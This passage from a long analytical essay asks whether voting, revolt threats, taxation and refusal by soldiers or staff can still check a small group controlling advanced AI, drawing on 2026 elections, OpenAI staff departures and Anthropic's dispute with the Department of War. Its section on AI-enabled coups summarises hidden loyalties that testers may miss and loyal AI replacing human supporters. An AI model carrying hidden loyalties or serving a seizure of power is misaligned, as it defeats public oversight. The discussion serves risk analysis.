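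Anything broader needs a state or national government. Trapnell reports that in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres, which no town could impose statewide. Some candidates took up the issue. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. The state's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

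These victories are harder to interpret because a vote for a candidate covers every issue at once. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November analysis by the news site Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A senator who won because of prices or health care has less reason to fear the voters who cared about data centres.

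*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in early December, described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable AI systems, none of which had become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a longer draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has produced many AI bills and made little progress towards enacting them. The longer draft also contained a clause that would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Such a clause could block those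 laws before Congress had passed much to replace them.

It is too early to call this a failure, since the winners of the November elections don't take their seats in Congress until January 2027. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's prediction that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas can force a company to hand over documents and send its executives to testify, but they can't make it run its systems differently. Stronger evidence over the next few years would be one of the bills passing with its penalties intact and a company then delaying or changing a system because of it. The regulator would also need the staff and tools to check a company's claims itself. In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the council had the formal power to block a merger but relied on Apex for the analysis.

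The later steps may well get harder. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that huge investments in AI have given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell suggests that if governments taxed AI companies heavily to support people who had lost their jobs, they might start to listen more to those companies, though this need not be undemocratic. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI could help to concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left. All three concern the future, so the 2026 elections can't yet confirm or refute them.

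### Whether the opinion is the public's own

The analysis so far assumes that controllers don't change voters' views. Controllers who could easily do so would not need to rig the count or bribe a legislator, because they could get what they wanted even if every later step worked perfectly.

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) presents a mathematical model of a ruling elite that wants one of two policies and can have it only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises faster than the share of people persuaded, so winning over 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as winning over 10%. In the simplest case, where the elite doesn't have to consider the future, it pays only if the policy is worth more to it than the cost of persuasion, and it stops once it reaches 50% support.

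Suppose the elite gains 1 unit from getting its way, and shifting a share x of the public costs it 25x² units. Shifting up to 20% of the public is then worth the cost. If 95% oppose clearing the forest, the elite would have to shift 45%, at a cost of about 5 units, so it gives up. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a tenth, shifting the same 45% costs about half a unit, and the elite goes ahead. In this model, a very large majority protects the public only while shifting enough people costs more than the elite would gain.

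An elite that expects to stay in power may want the opposite policy next year, so it prefers a public that is close to evenly split, because a small push can then create a majority for either policy. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split. Two rival elites that take turns in office may behave differently. Each might want a majority just large enough that the other won't pay to overturn it, which is about 70% in the example before the price cut. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, the rival can afford to overturn any majority, and in Kunievsky's simulations opinion drifts back towards an even split.

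If that is right, a public whose opinions a single elite had engineered would look deeply divided, and a 95% consensus would suggest that nobody had engineered it. This test relies on assumptions that may not hold. The elite in the model needs only a bare majority, but real controllers who feared protests might seek a much larger one, and controllers who could ignore elections might not try to persuade the public.

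The model also contains no data. Kunievsky cites recent studies of persuasion by language models, but assumes that the cost of persuasion is falling. Experiments can measure how many people a chatbot persuades, but whether that changes an outcome depends on the size of the majority. A chatbot that moved three voters in every hundred from the majority to the minority would reverse a 52–48 vote, but would only reduce a 95% consensus to 92%. Small shifts might add up over many years and many conversations, or they might fade between conversations.

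A view can still be someone's own if another person persuaded them of it. Campaigners against slavery persuaded many people, and the elite in Kunievsky's model could be benevolent and explain a good policy until the public accepts it. A better test is whether people would keep the view if they had good information, including about who had been trying to persuade them and why. This is close to asking whether the view belongs to their reflective values.

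Nobody can run that test on a whole country, but there are clues. It is a good sign if people held the view before the controllers had any stake in it, and if it is equally common among people who use different AI assistants or none. It is a better sign if people still hold the view after hearing the other side's case fairly and at length. A view that changes whenever the controllers' interests change is much more suspect, particularly if nothing else happened that would explain the change.

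The votes on data centres meet these standards fairly well. Many opponents were worried about their electricity bills, which they could read for themselves, and the results went against the industry's interests. The forest is a harder case because hardly anyone will ever visit it. Most people will have to rely on reports, and the eleven control the systems that survey the land. If those systems reported that disease had already killed the trees, many of the 95% might agree to the clearing.

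## Checking whether the public can withhold work, taxes or consent

Ordinary people once had to get the vote itself from a small ruling group. In 1830, rich landowners dominated the British Parliament, and very few other people could choose its members. Within a century every adult could. People without a vote could not remove the landowners at an election, so something else must have led the landowners to extend the vote. The same thing might also move the eleven controllers if voting fails to save the forest, since people could still strike, refuse to pay taxes or take to the streets.

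### Why a ruling group would share the vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites mainly did it to avoid revolution. In their model, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can overthrow it. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys some of the country's wealth. In quiet years it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. In years of unrest enough would survive to make a revolt worthwhile, unless the elite offers something better. In a simplified version, the smallest yearly offer that prevents a revolt is

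C = R − w

where R is what citizens would have each year after a revolt and w is what they have now. If R is smaller than w, the elite needn't offer anything.

In a hypothetical country that produces 100 units a year, citizens earn 40. A revolt would destroy half the economy and leave them with the other 50, so the elite has to give them 10 more units a year to prevent a revolt.

Citizens have no reason to believe the payments will last. A revolt would give them 50 every year, while the elite might pay 10 this year and stop as soon as the threat of revolt passed. Over ten years, counting each year equally, the revolt is worth 500 to them, while a single payment of 10 leaves them with 410. To match the revolt with one payment, the elite would have to pay 100, and it earns only 60. Sharing the vote avoids this problem because the poor are the majority and can then set taxes themselves, even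 in years when they pose no threat of revolt.

People who can often threaten a revolt are less likely to get the vote. If unrest came in five years out of ten, the elite could pay citizens 20 units in each of those years. Citizens would then be as well off as if they had revolted, and the elite would stay in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its rulers built a welfare state but kept real power from parliament until 1919. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, though readers can check the arithmetic in this example by hand.

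The British record fits the theory reasonably well. In November 1830 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after riots or mass agitation. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In South Korea and Taiwan, governments frightened by communism handed out land instead of widening the vote. South Korea's 1949 reform redistributed half the country's farmland. Neither country became a democracy until much later.

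The model assumes that once the elite has extended the vote, it can't take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but they think it is hard to shut people out again after political parties have formed. If advanced AI made that easy, the vote would be no more reliable than the promises it replaced.

### What automation does to the bargain

Suppose that AI takes over most jobs in the same invented country, and later takes over policing as well.

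| Situation | Citizens earn | A revolt would leave them | The elite must concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| AI does most of the work | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| AI also suppresses revolts | 5 | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, a revolt is less rewarding than before, because the owners could wipe or disable some of their systems as they lost power. But citizens have very little to lose, so the elite has to concede more. In the third row, cameras and automated guards have cut the chance of a successful revolt to one in ten. On average, a revolt would leave people with 3 units, less than the 5 they already have, so the elite can ignore them.

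Losing wages doesn't by itself end the public's leverage. It gives people more reason to revolt, and that pressure lasts until they lose the ability to do so. Strikes would stop working, because an employer loses nothing when someone it no longer needs stays at home. People who have lost their jobs would have to rely on disruption, and how long they could do so would depend on how long automated policing took to follow automated work.

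Economic growth could make concessions much cheaper. If AI raised the country's output from 100 to 1,000 units, a concession of 25 units would cost the elite 2.5% of output instead of 25%. Controllers under any real pressure might well pay quickly, but the public in the forest case wants something other than money.

The same arithmetic can include the forest. Suppose saving it is worth 6 units to the public, and people who overthrew the eleven would save it. In the first row, the eleven would have to offer either 16 units in cash, or 10 in cash and the forest. If clearing the land is worth only 4 units to the eleven, they will leave the trees standing. In the second row, people are trying to live on 5 units and might reasonably care more about food. If saving the forest is now worth only 1 unit to the public, the eleven will pay the extra unit and clear it, even though the public has more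 leverage than before.

That result depends on people's moral priorities weakening when they are poor, which isn't certain. People have gone to prison and gone hungry for causes. But a public would revolt to save a forest only if it had a demanding form of motivational convergence, in which people would make large sacrifices for the shared view as well as telling a pollster they hold it.

### Did fear of revolt really do it?

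There is little direct evidence of how much people feared a revolt that never happened. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck look for indirect evidence in a single vote. On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved the general principle of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Party discipline was loose, so members were largely free to vote as they chose. Aidt and Franck compared members from places with more and less violence, looked at local petitions and public meetings, and worked out which members stood to gain or lose personally from the bill.

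Violence in towns had some influence on the vote, but violence in the countryside didn't. Petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence. Self-interest also helped, since members were more likely to back the bill if their county was going to gain seats. The bill passed by one vote, so two more votes against it would have defeated it. Aidt and Franck estimate that removing any one of these influences would have been enough to do that.

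Their other study of the period, *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, gives the revolution theory more support. It counts the rural disturbances known as the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency, and finds that places exposed to more riots were more likely to elect a pro-reform Whig in 1831. The two results can both be right. Most members of parliament didn't live in the constituencies they represented, so the riots may have frightened local voters much more than their member. With two other economists, Aidt and Franck also studied nineteenth-century Europe and Africa. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats systematically led to reform.

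In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021) instead see the 1832 act as part of an effort to bring the government under parliament's control, which made it safer to give that government a stronger police force. Large investments in policing followed almost at once. If they are right, the reform that Acemoglu and Robinson treat as a concession to the crowd also helped the state control later crowds.

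*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, raises the broadest doubts. It concludes that elites' fear of being overthrown is unlikely to have been the main cause of democracy. Much of the evidence is about guns. Around the world, heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to have democracy, and Libyans, with about 15 guns per hundred people, still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership seems a weak test of whether the public can threaten elites. The British crowds that worried Grey were dangerous because they were large and lived in the cities, and people can hold a general strike without guns.

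Von Knebel's preferred explanations for why countries extended the vote rest largely on the need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers, which AI could end. The need for soldiers would explain why so many European countries extended the vote around major wars. Automation should worry someone who prefers these explanations more than someone who prefers the revolution theory, in which job losses at least add to the pressure.

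### Peaceful protest

The importance of petitions in 1831 raises the more hopeful possibility that protest works by showing politicians how much people care. Signing a petition or marching for a day takes time and is sometimes dangerous, so a large turnout is better evidence of this than an opinion poll. An undecided politician may then change sides, even with no prospect of violence. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan have argued that non-violent movements also helped to bring democracy to several countries in Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe.

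Mass protest can save the forest only if someone with power is unsure of public opinion or vulnerable to it. The members of parliament who voted in 1831 faced an election within weeks. The eleven already know that 95% of the public disagrees with them, so they would learn from a march only how strongly, and they may not care. The success rate of past movements is also a doubtful guide to the future, since every government they faced needed people to run its offices, power stations and railways, and to police marches. Whether police and soldiers would refuse to police protests is a separate matter, but the strikes that so often accompany them would hurt controllers less each year.

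### The case that AI ends this leverage

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, governments' need for their citizens may protect the public more than deliberate pressure such as voting. People tend to overlook this protection because nobody has yet seen a society without it. For over a century before the paper appeared in 2025, around 60% of American output went to pay for labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens productive or to give them a say.

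Some writers on AI call this the "intelligence curse", after the poor record of many countries rich in oil or minerals. It can happen without anyone wishing the public harm. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but a government that once recovered the cost of a school through its pupils' later taxes would now have to fund the school without expecting that money back.

A tax strike would lose much of its force as well. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

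(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how easily the taxable work shrinks. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the maximum revenue from taxing work falls from about 46% of GDP when owners get 40% of all income to under 5% when they get 95%. If every worker in the second economy refused to pay, the government could make up the loss with a modest increase in taxes on capital.

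*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the elite might withdraw from everyone else, a scenario Carvalho considers unlikely but catastrophic. A wealthy family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages, and spends the profits on food, clothes and cleaners, and the state taxes almost every step. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots that would grow its food and clean its house. The family would then sell nothing and employ nobody, so the state would have no transactions to tax. Medieval lords, by contrast, were tied to their stewards, blacksmiths and peasants by need and custom.

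Carvalho also points out that the companies controlling AI could withhold their services. If hospitals, banks and ministries all came to run on a few companies' AI systems, those companies could threaten to cut them off, much as workers can threaten a national strike. Governments would have a weak bargaining position, since they would be losing income tax just as more people needed support.

Some evidence already suggests that AI can weaken the public's ability to revolt. Carvalho cites work by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues showing that local governments in China have responded to unrest by buying AI facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced unrest. This is a small step from the second row of the table towards the third, although human police still have to make the arrests.

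Von Knebel mentions a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades, which might make rulers afraid of the public again. Their spread would arm anyone with a grievance, including those who want the forest cleared, so it is hard to recommend as a way to protect the public's influence.

### Living off oil

No state yet gets most of its money from AI, but many rentier states get most of theirs from sources such as oil and little from taxing their people's work. If the argument about AI is sound, these states should already be less responsive to their citizens.

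*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports were less democratic, and tested three possible reasons. Oil money might let a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so that people make fewer demands of it. It might pay for stronger security forces. Or growth based on oil might not bring the social changes that tend to come before democracy, such as more education and more specialised jobs. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

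But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences, rather than oil, may keep them autocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to address this by following each country over time, with data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income grows, or at least fall behind where it would otherwise have been. They found no systematic tendency of that kind. According to a reply by Andersen and Ross, Haber and Menaldo criticised earlier studies for confusing cause and effect and leaving out important variables. Autocracy may itself cause dependence on oil, for example, if an autocrat can't attract other industries.

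Two years later, Ross (2013), in a review of the research titled *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is a narrower claim than that oil prevents or destroys democracy. It suggests that AI would be more dangerous where the public already has little power, but it doesn't show what would happen to a working democracy that gained a new source of income.

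It also matters who receives the money. Oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the proceeds, so a country whose oil profits all go to foreign companies isn't a rentier state in this sense. The same will be true of AI. A government that hosts and taxes the leading companies might become independent of its workers, while one whose citizens use foreign AI could lose income tax revenue and get nothing to replace it.

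Rentier states differ in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In both, one man held power for decades. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in how rulers judge threats to their own survival. By their account, Omanis got hospitals partly because their ruler had some reason to fear losing power, which is close to the reasoning in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

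Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and voters could decide what to do with the money, much of which the state has saved in a public fund. One wealthy country can't prove that good institutions will survive any windfall, but Norway's experience suggests that the public should have control before the income arrives. AI may be a harder test than oil because it might replace teachers, engineers and soldiers, whereas Norway's government still needed nearly everyone it had needed before the oil.

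### Taxing or owning the machines

However, governments collect taxes because they can enforce the law, not because taxpayers are useful to them. The eleven own their data centres only because courts and police will uphold their title, so on paper they depend on the state at least as much as the unemployed do. Voters who do no work could still elect a government that taxes or buys AI companies and spends the money as the public wishes. If the government's own AI systems faithfully obeyed the law, voters' decisions could become easier to enforce than they are today.

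The reply holds as long as the formal powers work. At present, when officials ignore an election or a company ignores a law, people can still strike or protest. Suppose, for illustration, that voting fails on an important matter one time in ten, and that protest then fails to correct it one time in ten. The public loses 1% of the time. Without protest it would lose 10% of the time, and a loss might lead to lock-in, where people in the future can't undo it.

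Several proposals aim to give the public a claim on AI income before that happens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares many of them. Growiec and colleagues assume that production needs both physical machines and the thinking that directs them. Once AI can supply the thinking cheaply, chips and robots become scarce by comparison, and nearly all income goes to their owners. Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and shares in listed companies score above 0.9. The paper therefore favours either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the machines, or a basic income paid for by taxing capital and rising with it.

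A basic income and shares would distribute income about equally well, but shares are harder to take away. A basic income depends on a government choosing to pay it every year, which makes it much like the elite's promise of 10 units. Shares stay with their owner unless someone acts to remove them. That makes them a stronger commitment, although a company can dilute them by issuing new shares to its founders, and a government can seize them. Both basic income and shares still require courts that the controllers obey.

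Neither would do much to protect the forest unless it came with a vote. A public fund with 51% of the voting shares in the eleven's company could order the clearing to stop. The same stake in non-voting shares would only entitle the fund to 51% of the profits, which would give the public a financial reason to stop opposing the clearing. People who want public stakes in AI mainly to prevent poverty may not mind which kind they get, but the difference matters a great deal if the public's moral views are to shape decisions.

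Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small chunks of text that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the number used. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to every dollar spent on AI. Only final customers would pay it, so that it didn't discourage businesses from building on AI. The companies that run the computers would check the token count from outside. If that failed, they would charge an estimate based on typical use and, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever its developer is based, which would make it harder for developers to avoid the tax by moving profits to a tax haven.

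That last feature could be valuable to countries with many users and no leading AI company, because their governments would get an income that didn't depend on the goodwill of the United States or China. However, Irwin and colleagues list a veto by these AI superpowers among the main objections, along with the risk to innovation. They also treat models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem.

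Where power is most concentrated, the main weakness of a tax on sales is that owners can supply themselves. If the eleven, like the family with the car factory, use their own AI to run their own machines on their own land, they buy no tokens and there is no sale to tax. A tax on data centres would be harder to escape, because a power station is much harder to move abroad than a model, which can be copied in minutes. That tax would raise revenue, but the eleven would still make the decision about the forest unless the government was prepared to threaten them with a much higher bill.

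All of these measures would be easier to win early. Irwin and colleagues argue for passing token taxes before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. In the invented country, the elite would concede most in the second row, when people have lost their wages but can still revolt. Waiting until then would be risky, because people may not know when the third row has begun, and those living on 5 units may accept cash when they could have had voting shares.

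### Signs that leverage is fading

We would learn more about people's influence by seeing what happens when they withhold work, taxes or consent than by looking at their standard of living, which is a poor guide. Omanis became much healthier under a ruler they couldn't vote out, and rich controllers of AI could afford to be generous long after they had stopped needing anyone.

Strikes provide the simplest evidence. If dockers or power workers walk out and output falls the same day, their employer still needs them. If each strike does less damage than the last and the employer recovers faster, that need is disappearing, whatever is happening to wages. Union membership figures and company headcounts would not show this.

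Public revenue changes more slowly, but it is easier to measure. In 2022 taxes on company profits brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, and most of the rest came from people's work and spending. A steady rise in the share from company profits, particularly if a handful of AI companies paid most of it, would suggest that governments were starting to resemble rentier states. A fall in income tax revenue alone wouldn't show this, because a government might have cut the rate.

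A government's response to protest may be the best sign of whether the public still has influence. A government that feels threatened can give way or tighten control, and its budget should show the balance between the two over several protests. New laws and public spending after a wave of unrest suggest that protesters still have influence, while new cameras and drones with no change of policy suggest that they have less, especially if the next protest is smaller even though just as many people hold the view.

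None of these signs would give much time to react. Von Knebel cites a study of democracies that had begun to slide towards autocracy. Only about a fifth avoided a complete breakdown, even though their governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

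## Checking whether soldiers, officials, staff or AI systems can refuse

A ruler who wants to clear protesters out of a square needs people to do it. Those people grew up among the protesters, and if nearly everyone shares a moral view, most soldiers, clerks and technicians will share it too. Before automation, controllers like the eleven could have found nobody willing to cut down the forest, even if they owned it, won every court case and feared no revolt.

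How well this protects the forest depends on how many people the work requires and how easily the eleven can replace those who refuse. Suppose the work requires 20 people, the eleven hire them at random from a public that is 95% opposed, and one opponent in five would rather lose the job than help. Each recruit then has a 19% chance of refusing, and the chance that all 20 go along is about 1.5%. If machines reduce the number of people required to three, the chance that all of them go along rises to 53%.

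The eleven could also keep hiring. On average they would find 20 willing workers after approaching 25 people, so scattered refusals would mean little more than a few extra interviews. Refusal stops an order when replacements are scarce or slow to train, or when the order can't wait. A landowner can usually wait, but a president with a crowd outside the palace often can't, so armies are a good place to look for refusals that made a difference.

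### When armies refuse

A soldier who refuses an order alone may go to prison, but may soon be treated as a hero if the whole regiment refuses. Each soldier therefore has to guess what the others will do. A shared moral view helps only if soldiers know that they share it, and officers can punish them for discussing it even when they can't change what they believe.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 ended differently in Tunisia and Bahrain. In Tunisia, police shot protesters but the army did not, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January after 23 years in power. According to early reports, the army's chief, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire, though later accounts cast doubt on whether anyone gave the order. A month later, protesters in Bahrain occupied a roundabout in the capital. Saudi and Emirati forces arrived in March to support the monarchy, Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout,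 and the king stayed in power.

Tunisia's army was small and relied on conscripts, and Ben Ali had given power and money to the police and his own family instead. Its officers could expect to keep their careers without him. Bahrain's Sunni royal family ruled a mostly Shia population through forces that were largely Sunni, with many recruits from abroad. Those men had little in common with the protesters and much to lose if the protests succeeded. Eva Bellin's *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) emphasizes this difference between an army with its own rules and careers and one built from the ruler's relatives and dependants. Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) adds other influences, such as how united the officers are and what foreign powers might do. Foreign help clearly differed between the two countries, so comparing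 them can't show how much recruitment mattered by itself.

Still, Bahrain's example suggests that a ruler could get around a widely shared moral view by recruiting people who don't share it. If 95% of a country's ten million adults hold a view, half a million don't, which is more than enough people for an army.

A ruler may also be able to replace whoever refuses. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in command of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His refusal was brave and public-spirited, but other officers led the 38th in, and the army cleared the city. A court martial later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

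### Replacing the people who might refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could completely replace the soldiers and officials a leader depends on. Even dictators today need supporters, which limits what they can do. A leader would no longer have that need if loyal AI systems could do the supporters' work. After a coup, the leader could replace even the allies who helped carry it out.

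A leader could stage a coup without first automating the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They also warn that someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties that testers might find very hard to detect, and that a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

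They don't expect AI to be unconditionally loyal by default. Armies and governments would face pressure to buy systems that obey the law, but one scenario shows how that could still go wrong. During a crisis with a rival power, officials hurry to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots follow his orders. The builders train them to obey both him and the law, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at that stage. The robots might serve for years before the head of state gave an illegal order and the problem came to light.

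All this requires AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote, and soldiers might still refuse orders in an army that keeps people in charge of its weapons. But the chance of refusal can shrink long before AI replaces every soldier. If one operator supervises a hundred armed drones, a hundred operators can do what once took ten thousand soldiers, and a ruler can personally vet a hundred people for loyalty.

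### Walking out of an AI company

The people who build AI are few, well paid and hard to replace, which should give them more leverage than most workers. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within the week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

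The threat worked because almost everyone joined it, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and OpenAI could not have found 700 replacements. The episode is less encouraging as evidence that staff will act for the public. They used their leverage to restore an executive who had been removed by the board responsible for overseeing him, and many owned stakes in the company that would have lost value if it had collapsed. Some surely also acted from loyalty or principle, but an outsider can't easily separate these motives because they all supported the same demand.

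The departures of autumn 2026 were more clearly about the public's safety but involved far fewer people. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warning that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. The three dispute that account and said they feared the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

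These people drew much attention to their concerns, which may influence voters or legislators, but neither company needed any one of them the way OpenAI had needed its 700. Resignations also change who is left. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio titled an October post *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Suppose 30 of a company's 100 key engineers would refuse a dangerous order, and 25 of those 30 take his advice. The share who would refuse drops from 30% to under 7%. Their leaving might still do good if it slowed the company down or warned the public, but it would also make the company easier to command.

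AI may be weakening the collective threat as well. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). People increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten engineers are unnecessary. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26% of the company's overall research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

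About 70 OpenAI employees had not signed the letter, and in 2023 they could not have run the company alone. If AI had let each of them do the work of eleven people, they could have, and the board might have let the rest go. Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, although the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work.

### When a company refuses a government

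A company can refuse as a whole, as Anthropic did in 2026 with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

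On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave them until 27 February to agree, or he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

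Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers, but argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

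President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In his view, the company was the small group trying to overrule everyone else. This is a serious objection to treating a company's refusal as a way for public values to shape decisions, since Amodei, unlike Trump, had not been elected.

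Amodei could reply that buying Americans' data without a warrant had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. But Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which suggests its leaders would have refused whatever the public thought. If so, public opinion may have agreed with the refusal without causing it.

The courts disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August the District Court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. The Department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the Department has deployed it. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the Department's negotiator had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Joel Thayer of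 the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Department in a separate case under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought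 a rehearing was likely.

Whoever wins the case, the Department may keep its new suppliers, since even the District Court agreed that it could buy AI from anyone it liked. The Department needed time to switch, and Trump's order allowed up to six months. He threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help in the meantime. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, expected the rest to follow within weeks. The refusal therefore delayed the Department by about seven months, and Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in contracts as a result.

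The Department easily found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Trump's order, and by May eight companies had agreed to supply the Department's classified networks for lawful use. The South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX* reports that those deals went ahead while some technology workers were raising concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Filing a brief does not deprive an employer of staff, as 700 resignations would.

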